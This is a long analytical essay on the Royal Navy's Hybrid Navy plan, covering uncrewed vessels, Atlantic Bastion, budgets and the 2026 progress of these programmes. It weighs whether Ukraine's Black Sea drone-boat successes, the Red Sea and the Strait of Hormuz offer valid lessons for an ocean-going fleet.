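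In April 2026 Jenkins said the change was "not about replacing existing capabilities", which sounds much like Key. This is true of the crewed ships now in service, but less so of the ones the navy had expected to build. The ministry has dropped its plans for the Type 83 destroyer and the Type 32 frigate in favour of the mixed fleet, which will eventually replace the Type 45 destroyers too. But Jenkins is more cautious about carriers than Key was. He wants a "hybrid" air wing by the end of the decade, with drones flying alongside crewed F-35B jets.

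Atlantic Bastion depends on AI more than any other part of the plan. It is a network of sensors, ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels for finding Russian submarines between the Mid-Atlantic Ridge and the Norwegian Sea, and is meant to protect Britain's nuclear-armed submarines and the cables and pipelines on the seabed. Underwater sensors record far more sound than people can listen to, so the ministry intends to use AI to help detect submarines in the recordings, and has set aside £20 million to process more of this data. This is close to what Key asked for in 2023. It draws little on Ukraine's experience, because Ukraine's drone boats did not have to hunt submarines.

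The budget is more conservative than Jenkins's rule. The ministry plans to spend £1.5 billion on the Hybrid Navy in the four years to spring 2030, including at least £1.3 billion for ships and underwater vessels and almost £240 million for carrier drones. Over the same period it will spend £5.7 billion, nearly four times as much, on the crewed Type 26 and Type 31 frigates. Minehunting, which is becoming largely uncrewed, gets a further £1.3 billion. Part of the difference comes from frigates the navy ordered long before Jenkins took over.

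Jenkins cites the Black Sea much more directly than Key did. In April he called it, along with the land war in Ukraine and the fighting in the Gulf, "hard evidence" that uncrewed systems were turning the tide of battle. A month later he said that drones and autonomy had become "dominant and decisive", according to Navy Leaders' *First Sea Lord Delivers Keynote at Combined Naval Event 2026* (2026). Naval News' *First Sea Lord insists no alternative to Hybrid Navy* (2026), a report on the same speech, describes the Hybrid Navy as informed and influenced by Ukraine's successes in the Black Sea.

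There is good evidence for part of this claim. Ukraine's boats did sink warships, and Jenkins was careful to credit long-range strikes as well. But he treated drones and autonomy as the same thing, and the Black Sea evidence is mostly about remotely controlled boats. An escort that keeps station on a frigate in an Atlantic gale using AI has to do the steering that a Ukrainian pilot did remotely.

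Jenkins also cited a wargame that the navy held at Southwick Park in March 2026. He said that the hybrid fleet had three times as many missiles as the current fleet and a notably better chance of completing its missions. The navy set the number of missiles when it chose which fleet to test, so the better chance of success is the more interesting result. But that result depends on how well the players assumed that unbuilt ships would work, and Jenkins did not give those assumptions.

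### Progress by December 2026

Small boats are the most advanced part of the Hybrid Navy. By late April 2026 the navy had received 20 from the British company Kraken under Project Beehive, and Jenkins said in May that the first ten had arrived in just six days. The 1st Autonomous Squadron, commissioned at Portsmouth on 5 November, took over from Beehive, according to Allison (2026) in *Royal Navy commissions its first autonomous squadron*. The squadron has about 180 people, as many as a Type 23 frigate, so uncrewed boats do not necessarily solve a shortage of sailors. At the ceremony, a control hub directed its boats around the harbour. This looks closer to Ukraine's methods than the word "autonomous" suggests, though people in a hub can also supervise boats that steer themselves.

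The boats have been slower to deploy. In May Jenkins said the Beehive boats would be among the first hybrid systems to go to the Gulf, where Britain was joining a multinational effort to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. In June the ministry said it was already fielding hybrid equipment and had put £120 million into the Gulf mission, partly for drone boats. But in November the BBC reported that the squadron's boats would make their first operational deployment in the coming months (Fox and Lion, *Royal Navy Commissions First Autonomous Boat Squadron*, 2026). If so, they had not yet deployed to the Gulf.

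Atlantic Bastion is roughly on schedule. In September 2025 Jenkins promised that the first sensors would be in the water in 2026, and in April he specified uncrewed gliders, which drift slowly through the sea while listening for submarines. On 10 November he said that Atlantic Net, the first phase of Bastion, would start operating within months, with the company Ocean Infinity (Fox and Lion, *UK begins biggest Royal Navy rebuild since Second World War*, 2026). *UK to deter Russian undersea threats in Atlantic Net initiative* (Chapman, 2026) puts the investment at £90 million. Jenkins promised only the first sensors for 2026, not a working network, so he could keep that promise even if Atlantic Net does not start until 2027.

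The carrier drone is about a year late. In September 2025 Jenkins intended to launch a jet-powered drone from a carrier "as soon as next year" (2026). By April 2026 he was again saying "next year", which now meant 2027. He announced in November that the navy would sign a statement of intent with the American company Northrop Grumman to prepare its TALON drone for trials. The aim is now a demonstration in British waters in 2027 that includes a launch from a carrier. The words "as soon as" had left room for delay, and the launch was meant only to test the idea.

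The deadline for the uncrewed escorts has not yet passed, but it may have moved. In September 2025 Jenkins wanted the first one sailing beside a warship "within the next two years", which meant by September 2027. He used the same words in April 2026, which would move the deadline to April 2028, though he may just have been reusing a line from the earlier speech.

The ministry has a looser target of bringing the first large autonomous vessels into service by 2030, including a prototype missile ship and extra-large uncrewed submarines. This does not contradict Jenkins, because a ship can sail with a frigate in a trial long before it is ready for service. As of 20 November the government had not published precise dates for Types 91 to 94, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commits £1.5 Billion to Hybrid Navy and Uncrewed Fleet* (2026). Thomas (2026) reported in *Exposing the flaw in the UK’s Type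 91 drone ships* that the missile launcher the Type 91 needs may not exist yet.

The navy also needs rules for these ships. Jenkins said in May that current regulation was "not fit for purpose", and hoped that a new bill would let companies test and certify uncrewed vessels more quickly. Allison (2026) reported in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* that the ministry and the Defence Maritime Regulator were still working out in September how to regulate and classify them.

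## Whether the lessons carry over to an ocean-going navy

Ukraine fought in an enclosed sea, close to its own coast, against a fleet that could not bring in replacements. The Royal Navy, an ocean-going (blue-water) navy, has to operate far from home for long periods. Critics of its plans argue that these differences make the Black Sea a poor guide. They are right on several points, but most of their objections apply more to the government's plans than to what Key said.

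### Sea denial and sea control

In *Uncrewed and untested. Some wrong lessons*, a 2026 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Jennifer Parker argues that Britain has misread the campaign. Ukraine needed sea denial, and it could bring in weapons and supplies over its land borders. Nearly 90% of Britain's freight trade travels by sea, so Britain also needs sea control, which requires ships that can stay for long periods where they are needed.

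Parker also compares the vessels. Ukraine's remotely controlled boats were 5 to 8 metres long. Industry concepts suggest that the navy's planned uncrewed missile, anti-submarine and radar ships could be 80 to 100 metres long and displace 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes. A Ukrainian boat has to work for one trip, whereas these ships might have to run for months with no engineer aboard, and their missiles would also need regular attention. Without defences they will be obvious targets, but defences will add cost and maintenance. They will also depend on radio links that an enemy will try to jam, which is the only one of these problems that Ukraine's success provides evidence about.

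David Blagden, a professor who spoke to Parliament's Defence Committee in April 2026, had similar doubts. According to Forces News' *1SL bets on Hybrid Navy*, he said that if a large uncrewed ship breaks down, the navy must either send a crewed ship to help or abandon it. He also saw a dilemma over control, because an autonomous ship might escalate a crisis when nobody wants it to, but an enemy can jam a remotely controlled one or attack the few centres that direct it.

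One reply is that Britain also needs sea denial. Parker accepts this for the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap, which Russia's northern submarines cross to reach the Atlantic. But Ukraine's aim carries over much better than its method. Ukraine denied the sea to surface ships, which an operator can see through a camera, while Britain's hardest task in the gap is to find submarines.

Ukraine's methods are more relevant to Russian surface ships off northern Europe. Kaushal, the RUSI sea power specialist, expects that in a war these ships might fire cruise missiles at civilian targets while staying close to the air defences of Kaliningrad or Russia's northern bases. Governments would then demand that their navies attack the ships, whatever the military value. Ukraine has attacked defended ships at Sevastopol, but this took many weapons. Kaushal understands that Ukraine received 300 cruise missiles, though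 he does not know how many it fired at the fleet, and each reported missile strike seems to have followed days of attacks by aerial drones. Britain would have other uses for its missiles at the same time.

Small craft can also help with sea control near a hostile shore. In RUSI's *Lessons from the Black and Red Sea*, Kaushal argues that for 50 years navies that dominated the open ocean have struggled to control the movement of goods from a distance. Sri Lanka's navy, for example, could not stop the Tamil Tigers' supply ships until it used fast attack craft closer to the shore. He thinks the Royal Navy needs small vessels for this work, but says they cannot operate without support and cover from larger ships and aircraft.

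Some supporters of the Hybrid Navy admit that the Atlantic is different. Steve Prest, writing for Forces News, concedes that direct lessons from Ukraine "only get you so far" there. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, was less careful when he said "if it doesn't work in Ukraine, I don't want to buy it", and The Spectator criticised his remark on grounds of geography. Taken literally, his rule would exclude much of the equipment Britain needs to hunt submarines, because Ukraine has had little reason to try it.

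Most of Parker's objection does not apply to Key, because he insisted that sea control still mattered as well as sea denial. But he credited Ukraine with new thinking about both, and there is much less evidence for control than for denial. The evidence for control is mainly a grain route that followed the coast closely, which is of little use for working out how to escort merchant ships across an ocean.

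### How dangerous the Black Sea was for ships

Kaushal has also questioned whether the campaign shows that large ships have become unusually vulnerable. Writing about two and a half years into the war, he put Russia's losses at 22 vessels, or 0.03 per 100 ship-days (a ship-day is one day spent by one ship in the theatre). He compared this rate with those of the American fleet off Okinawa in 1945, which faced Japanese suicide aircraft, and the British task force in the Falklands in 1982.

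| Campaign | Ships lost per 100 ship-days | Damaging hits per 100 ship-days |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in the Black Sea | 0.03 | Not given |
| United States off Okinawa | About 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Britain in the Falklands | Not given | 1.35 |

On these figures, the American loss rate was nearly seven times Russia's, yet the Americans won. The Falklands figure is much higher, but it counts damaging hits, so it should be compared with the 0.44 for Okinawa and not with Russia's losses. Counting damaging hits would raise the Russian figure, though probably not enough to change the ranking. If Ukraine had damaged two more ships for every one it sank, the Russian rate would still be only 0.09.

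The number of ship-days matters more. At Kaushal's rate of 0.03 losses per 100 ship-days, 22 losses imply about 73,000 ship-days. Over two and a half years, or about 913 days, that is an average of about 80 vessels in the theatre. Smart and Pfarrer count only 56 warships and submarines at the start of the war, so Kaushal probably included smaller craft or support ships. With 56 vessels the rate would be about 0.04, which is still low.

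A more serious problem is that ship-days include ships sheltering in port as well as ships on patrol. Every quiet day at Novorossiysk lowered the loss rate, even though keeping the ships there was a large part of Ukraine's aim. The American and British fleets stayed and fought, so they were exposed to attack on most of their ship-days.

If only 11,000 of the 73,000 ship-days were dangerous, or 15%, Russia's rate on those days would equal the American rate off Okinawa. But leaving out every day in port would also be wrong, because Ukraine hit many of its targets there. A fair calculation would separate the days at Sevastopol from the safer ones further east, which Kaushal does not do. His figures are good evidence that Russia's losses were not historically high for the time its ships spent in the theatre, but weak evidence about how long a large ship would have survived if Russia had kept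 it off Odesa.

Losses also depend on how long the war lasts. At 0.2 losses per 100 ship-days, a fleet that stayed off Okinawa for the whole 82-day battle would lose about 16% of its ships. Russia's rate was much lower, but over two and a half years of war it added up to about 27%. At 27%, the Royal Navy would lose three or four of its current 13 destroyers and frigates. Kaushal writes that a limited loss rate can cripple a fleet over time because ships are so hard to replace. He concludes that a navy with a choice should usually seek an early decision, even at some risk.

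These figures barely weaken Key's warning about British ships, which can be true even if sailors faced greater danger in 1945. But Okinawa, like Gallipoli, is a reason to doubt his phrase "something completely new".

### Russia's weaknesses and the ships it lost

Many of the ships Ukraine hit were poorly armed. Kaushal lists *Ropucha*-class landing ships, which carried supplies for the Russian army, as well as minesweepers and patrol boats. Large warships, apart from the *Moskva*, were relatively safe. Many of the ships hit were also in port, where they could not manoeuvre. A modern destroyer under way, with an alert crew and aircraft overhead, would be a much harder target than most of them.

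Russia was also bad at finding ships. In 2022 it controlled the air and sea around the landing ship *Yuriy Olefirenko*, one of Ukraine's last naval vessels, which was firing its guns in support of troops near Kherson. Russia still failed for months to hit the ship, and eventually sank it in port. Kaushal blames poor coordination between Russia's services and a shortage of satellites for tracking moving ships at long range. He understands that the United States was helping Ukraine find ships by giving it satellite data 32 times a day.

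This makes it harder to imagine Russia doing to a British task group in mid-ocean what Ukraine did to the Black Sea Fleet. China would be a more capable opponent. A weaker enemy could also get another country's help to find ships, as the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, did in the Red Sea when an Iranian ship, the *Behshad*, helped them aim their missiles. Britain might be unable to attack such a ship without widening the war.

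Harbours are a greater concern. Kaushal considers Portsmouth relatively safe, mainly because Russian cruise missiles would have to travel a long way, but he worries more about ports near a war zone, such as Gothenburg in Sweden and Duqm in Oman. The Benghazi raid, which took place after he wrote this, suggests that distance protects a port less than he assumed, at least if an enemy can launch boats from somewhere nearer.

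Alessio Patalano, the professor who faulted Russia for failing to protect its ships in Crimea, told Forces News that Britain needed new ways to protect its own ships. He suggested placing mobile long-range missiles on land near important points, which would free destroyers for other work.

Iran's navy, like Russia's, has recently lost ships in port. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and by 11 March they had put more than 60 Iranian ships out of action, many of them beside a pier, according to Jensen's *How to Lose a Navy in 10 Days*. They used overwhelming air power, so the campaign provides little evidence about drone boats. But it does suggest that Russian incompetence was not the only reason ships in Crimea were vulnerable.

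Key said little about Russia's mistakes, so an audience could have concluded that Ukraine's methods would work as well against anyone. Russia's failure to rethink its defences in time supports his practical advice that Britain should rethink its own. But the omission weakens the claim that a country with almost no warships can push back a much larger fleet, because Ukraine did so against a careless enemy and with a powerful friend supplying much of the information. Key did not discuss how far Ukraine's success depended on either advantage.

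### Warships and merchant ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf

Britain has had its own test of ship defence in the Red Sea, where the Houthis began firing missiles and drones at ships in late 2023. The navy sent HMS *Diamond*, a Type 45 destroyer, to help protect them. Key told the Sea Power Conference in May 2024 that it was "fascinating to see just how well she performed". The quotation in UK Defence Journal is garbled, but he seems to have meant that the navy had not experienced combat that intense since 1982. When Kaushal wrote his commentaries, the Houthis had not hit a coalition warship, even with attacks combining drones, anti-ship missiles and ballistic missiles.

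Merchant shipping did much worse. The Houthis hit merchant ships fairly often, and most companies sent their vessels round Africa instead. Jackson (2026) notes in *The Price of Doubt* that container traffic through the Suez Canal fell by about 75% and did not recover. The coalition was winning nearly every engagement but did not bring the trade back.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Iran announced in early March that it was closing the strait. By mid-March the strait was "functionally closed", according to Chatham House's *Conflict in the Strait of Hormuz is spilling into the Indian Ocean* (2026), even though the United States claimed to have destroyed Iran's navy. Iran still had missiles, aerial drones and small boats. Someone also used explosive drone boats in at least two attacks on tankers, as ARY News' *Sea drones target oil tankers in the Middle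 East* reported. The first attack killed a crew member of the *MKD Vyom* off Oman on 1 March.

On 7 May Iran attacked three American destroyers with missiles, drones and small boats, and the US military said that none was hit (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*). In September Iran fired missiles at an American aircraft carrier and a destroyer, again without success (Ma, 2026, *After hitting oil tankers, Iran targets Navy warships and U.S. retaliates*). This is strong evidence against the idea that cheap weapons have made well-defended warships useless, even in narrow waters. It is weaker evidence about drone boats, because these accounts do not mention Iran using any against the warships.

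By 3 December, however, the International Maritime Organization had confirmed 151 ship incidents and the deaths of 26 seafarers since the war began. Ships made 339 crossings in the week to 25 November, about 65% below the pre-war level, according to Schuler's *IMO Confirms More Than 150 Ship Incidents as Attacks Surge* (2026). *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (ABC News, 2026) found that attacks were more frequent in October and November than in any earlier month of the war.

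Jackson, an officer in the US Marines, used insurance to explain the gap between the two records. An insurer cares less about how many missiles a destroyer stops than about the chance that the next one gets through, so a steady threat can keep traffic away even if few attacks succeed. He argued that more tactical success would not bring the ships back. Later figures partly contradict this. Traffic rose from below a tenth of its pre-war level in late May to about a third by late November, with American military help, even as the attacks got worse. Part of the recovery came from small tankers that crossed with their tracking systems off and transferred their oil to larger ships outside.

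Jackson and Kaushal disagree about how to end such a threat. Kaushal sees a shrinking role for convoys and argues that attacking the enemy has usually worked better. He cites Operation Praying Mantis, the American attack on Iran's navy in 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War. Jackson gives more credit to an earlier decision to put the American flag on 11 Kuwaiti tankers, which moved much of the risk to the US government. The evidence from 2026 favours Jackson so far, because destroying most of Iran's navy did not reopen the strait.

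Warships also run out of missiles. A Type 45 carries 48 Aster interceptors, which cost much more than many of the weapons they shoot down. Its crew cannot safely reload the launcher at sea in even moderate waves, so the ship has to return to port, and an enemy may have attacked the nearest one. In the Red Sea, fighter jets from an American carrier helped by shooting down some of the threats. Kaushal thinks keeping a fleet supplied may be harder than protecting it.

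The supply ships are vulnerable. Tankers and stores ships have few weapons or none, and Britain has few of these ships. An enemy that cannot sink a destroyer may be able to send it home by hitting the ship that carries its fuel. Anadolu Agency's *US-contracted vessel struck in Iranian attack near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) relayed a report that Iranian drones and a missile had hit a ship working for the American military in September, injuring some of those aboard.

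Drone boats can also stay below a ship's radar horizon for a long time, so defending against them would further strain the Royal Navy's few helicopters. In a partial parallel, American attack helicopters fought Iran's crewed fast boats in the Gulf in May 2026, according to Tell's *US Warships Destroy Iranian Boats in Strait of Hormuz Showdown* (2026).

Events in the Gulf and the Red Sea support both of Key's main lessons. Large warships can defend themselves if their crews prepare, and a blockade can do great harm even when the blockading side has lost most of its navy. But Key said that NATO needed the means to keep trade moving without saying what those means were. The fighting since then suggests that good warships are only part of what is needed.

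### Adding to the fleet or replacing it

Patalano thinks the debate about whether fleets are obsolete misses the larger change in the sensors and weapons that ships carry. "Fleets will remain absolutely central", he told Forces News in February 2024, because a state cannot send people across an ocean without one. But he wanted the fleet to change into a "thousand-ship Navy" that included uncrewed vessels and aircraft. Huminski makes a similar case in Engelsberg Ideas, pointing out that torpedoes and sea mines did not make fleets obsolete either.

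Kaushal recommends improving the ships a navy already has while it develops new ones. The American *Arleigh Burke* destroyers did well in the Red Sea with software that the US Navy had been improving for four decades. Ukraine likewise fitted Storm Shadow missiles to old Soviet-designed Su-24 aircraft. Kaushal suggests letting British destroyers use targeting data from the carriers' F-35 jets, as some American ships can. A destroyer could then fire at a threat beyond its own radar horizon, and the jets would not have to use up their own missiles.

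The French navy's experience in the 1880s is a warning about moving too fast. A school of naval thought called the Jeune École held that torpedo boats and submarines had made large warships obsolete. One of its leaders, Admiral Théophile Aube, became navy minister in 1886, and his reforms left France with what one commentator called a "fleet of experiments". RUSI's *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Raid on Sevastopol and the Future of War at Sea* notes that the school was broadly right that these weapons would change naval warfare but overstated their impact.

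Jenkins has little patience with this kind of caution. In May 2026 he said the navy had "no time to pander to cynicism or traditionalists", as UK Defence Journal reported. *First Sea Lord admits allies struggling with Russian subs* (Allison, 2026), from late August, covers a podcast interview in which Jenkins said that if Britain had not moved to autonomous warfare and fought an opponent that had, "we will probably lose". He drew this lesson from the Black Sea and Hormuz, and compared today's doubters to people who had thought steam would never replace sail.

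His examples don't fully support his conclusion. Ukraine's boats were mostly under remote control, and in Hormuz a largely crewed American fleet has beaten off the attacks on its warships. The comparison with steam is also selective, because it leaves out cases like the Jeune École, where the sceptics were partly right. Kaushal, in RUSI's *Future of the Royal Navy*, called the British plans "more radical" than those of allies or adversaries. If so, Britain may have more time to test its ideas than Jenkins's warning implies, although Russia and Iran could change their plans quickly.

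Jenkins was more careful in the rest of the interview. He said that the Atlantic was very different from the Black Sea or Hormuz, and that crewed warships would not become irrelevant. The navy's wargames had shown "time and again" that it still needed them, though "further back" and in a slightly different role, according to UK Defence Journal. This answers the sceptics better than his warning about losing, because it accepts part of their case. But the crewed ships that control the uncrewed ones would still be likely targets, and Kaushal considers their ability to survive unproven.

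Blagden adds that an uncrewed ship may deter an enemy less, because attacking it would kill nobody. He noted that Iran had fired on American drones even before the two countries were at war. In September 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit an American uncrewed vessel near Hormuz, according to Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026). That does little to test his argument, because by then Iran was also firing on crewed warships. Key had a related worry that neither side in a war will feel the jeopardy unless people are in physical danger.

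Key's description of uncrewed systems as "complementary" is therefore close to what Patalano, Kaushal and, in his more careful statements, Jenkins believe. The objection that drones cannot replace a fleet does not apply to it, but it does not settle what the navy should give up to pay for them. By Parker's count, the government plans at least 19 crewed frigates and Common Combat Vessels, compared with 13 destroyers and frigates today and 48 in 1990. The crewed fleet would therefore grow from its present low point under this plan. But it will rely on uncrewed ships to carry many of its missiles, and will have to fight without those ships if they arrive late or do not work.
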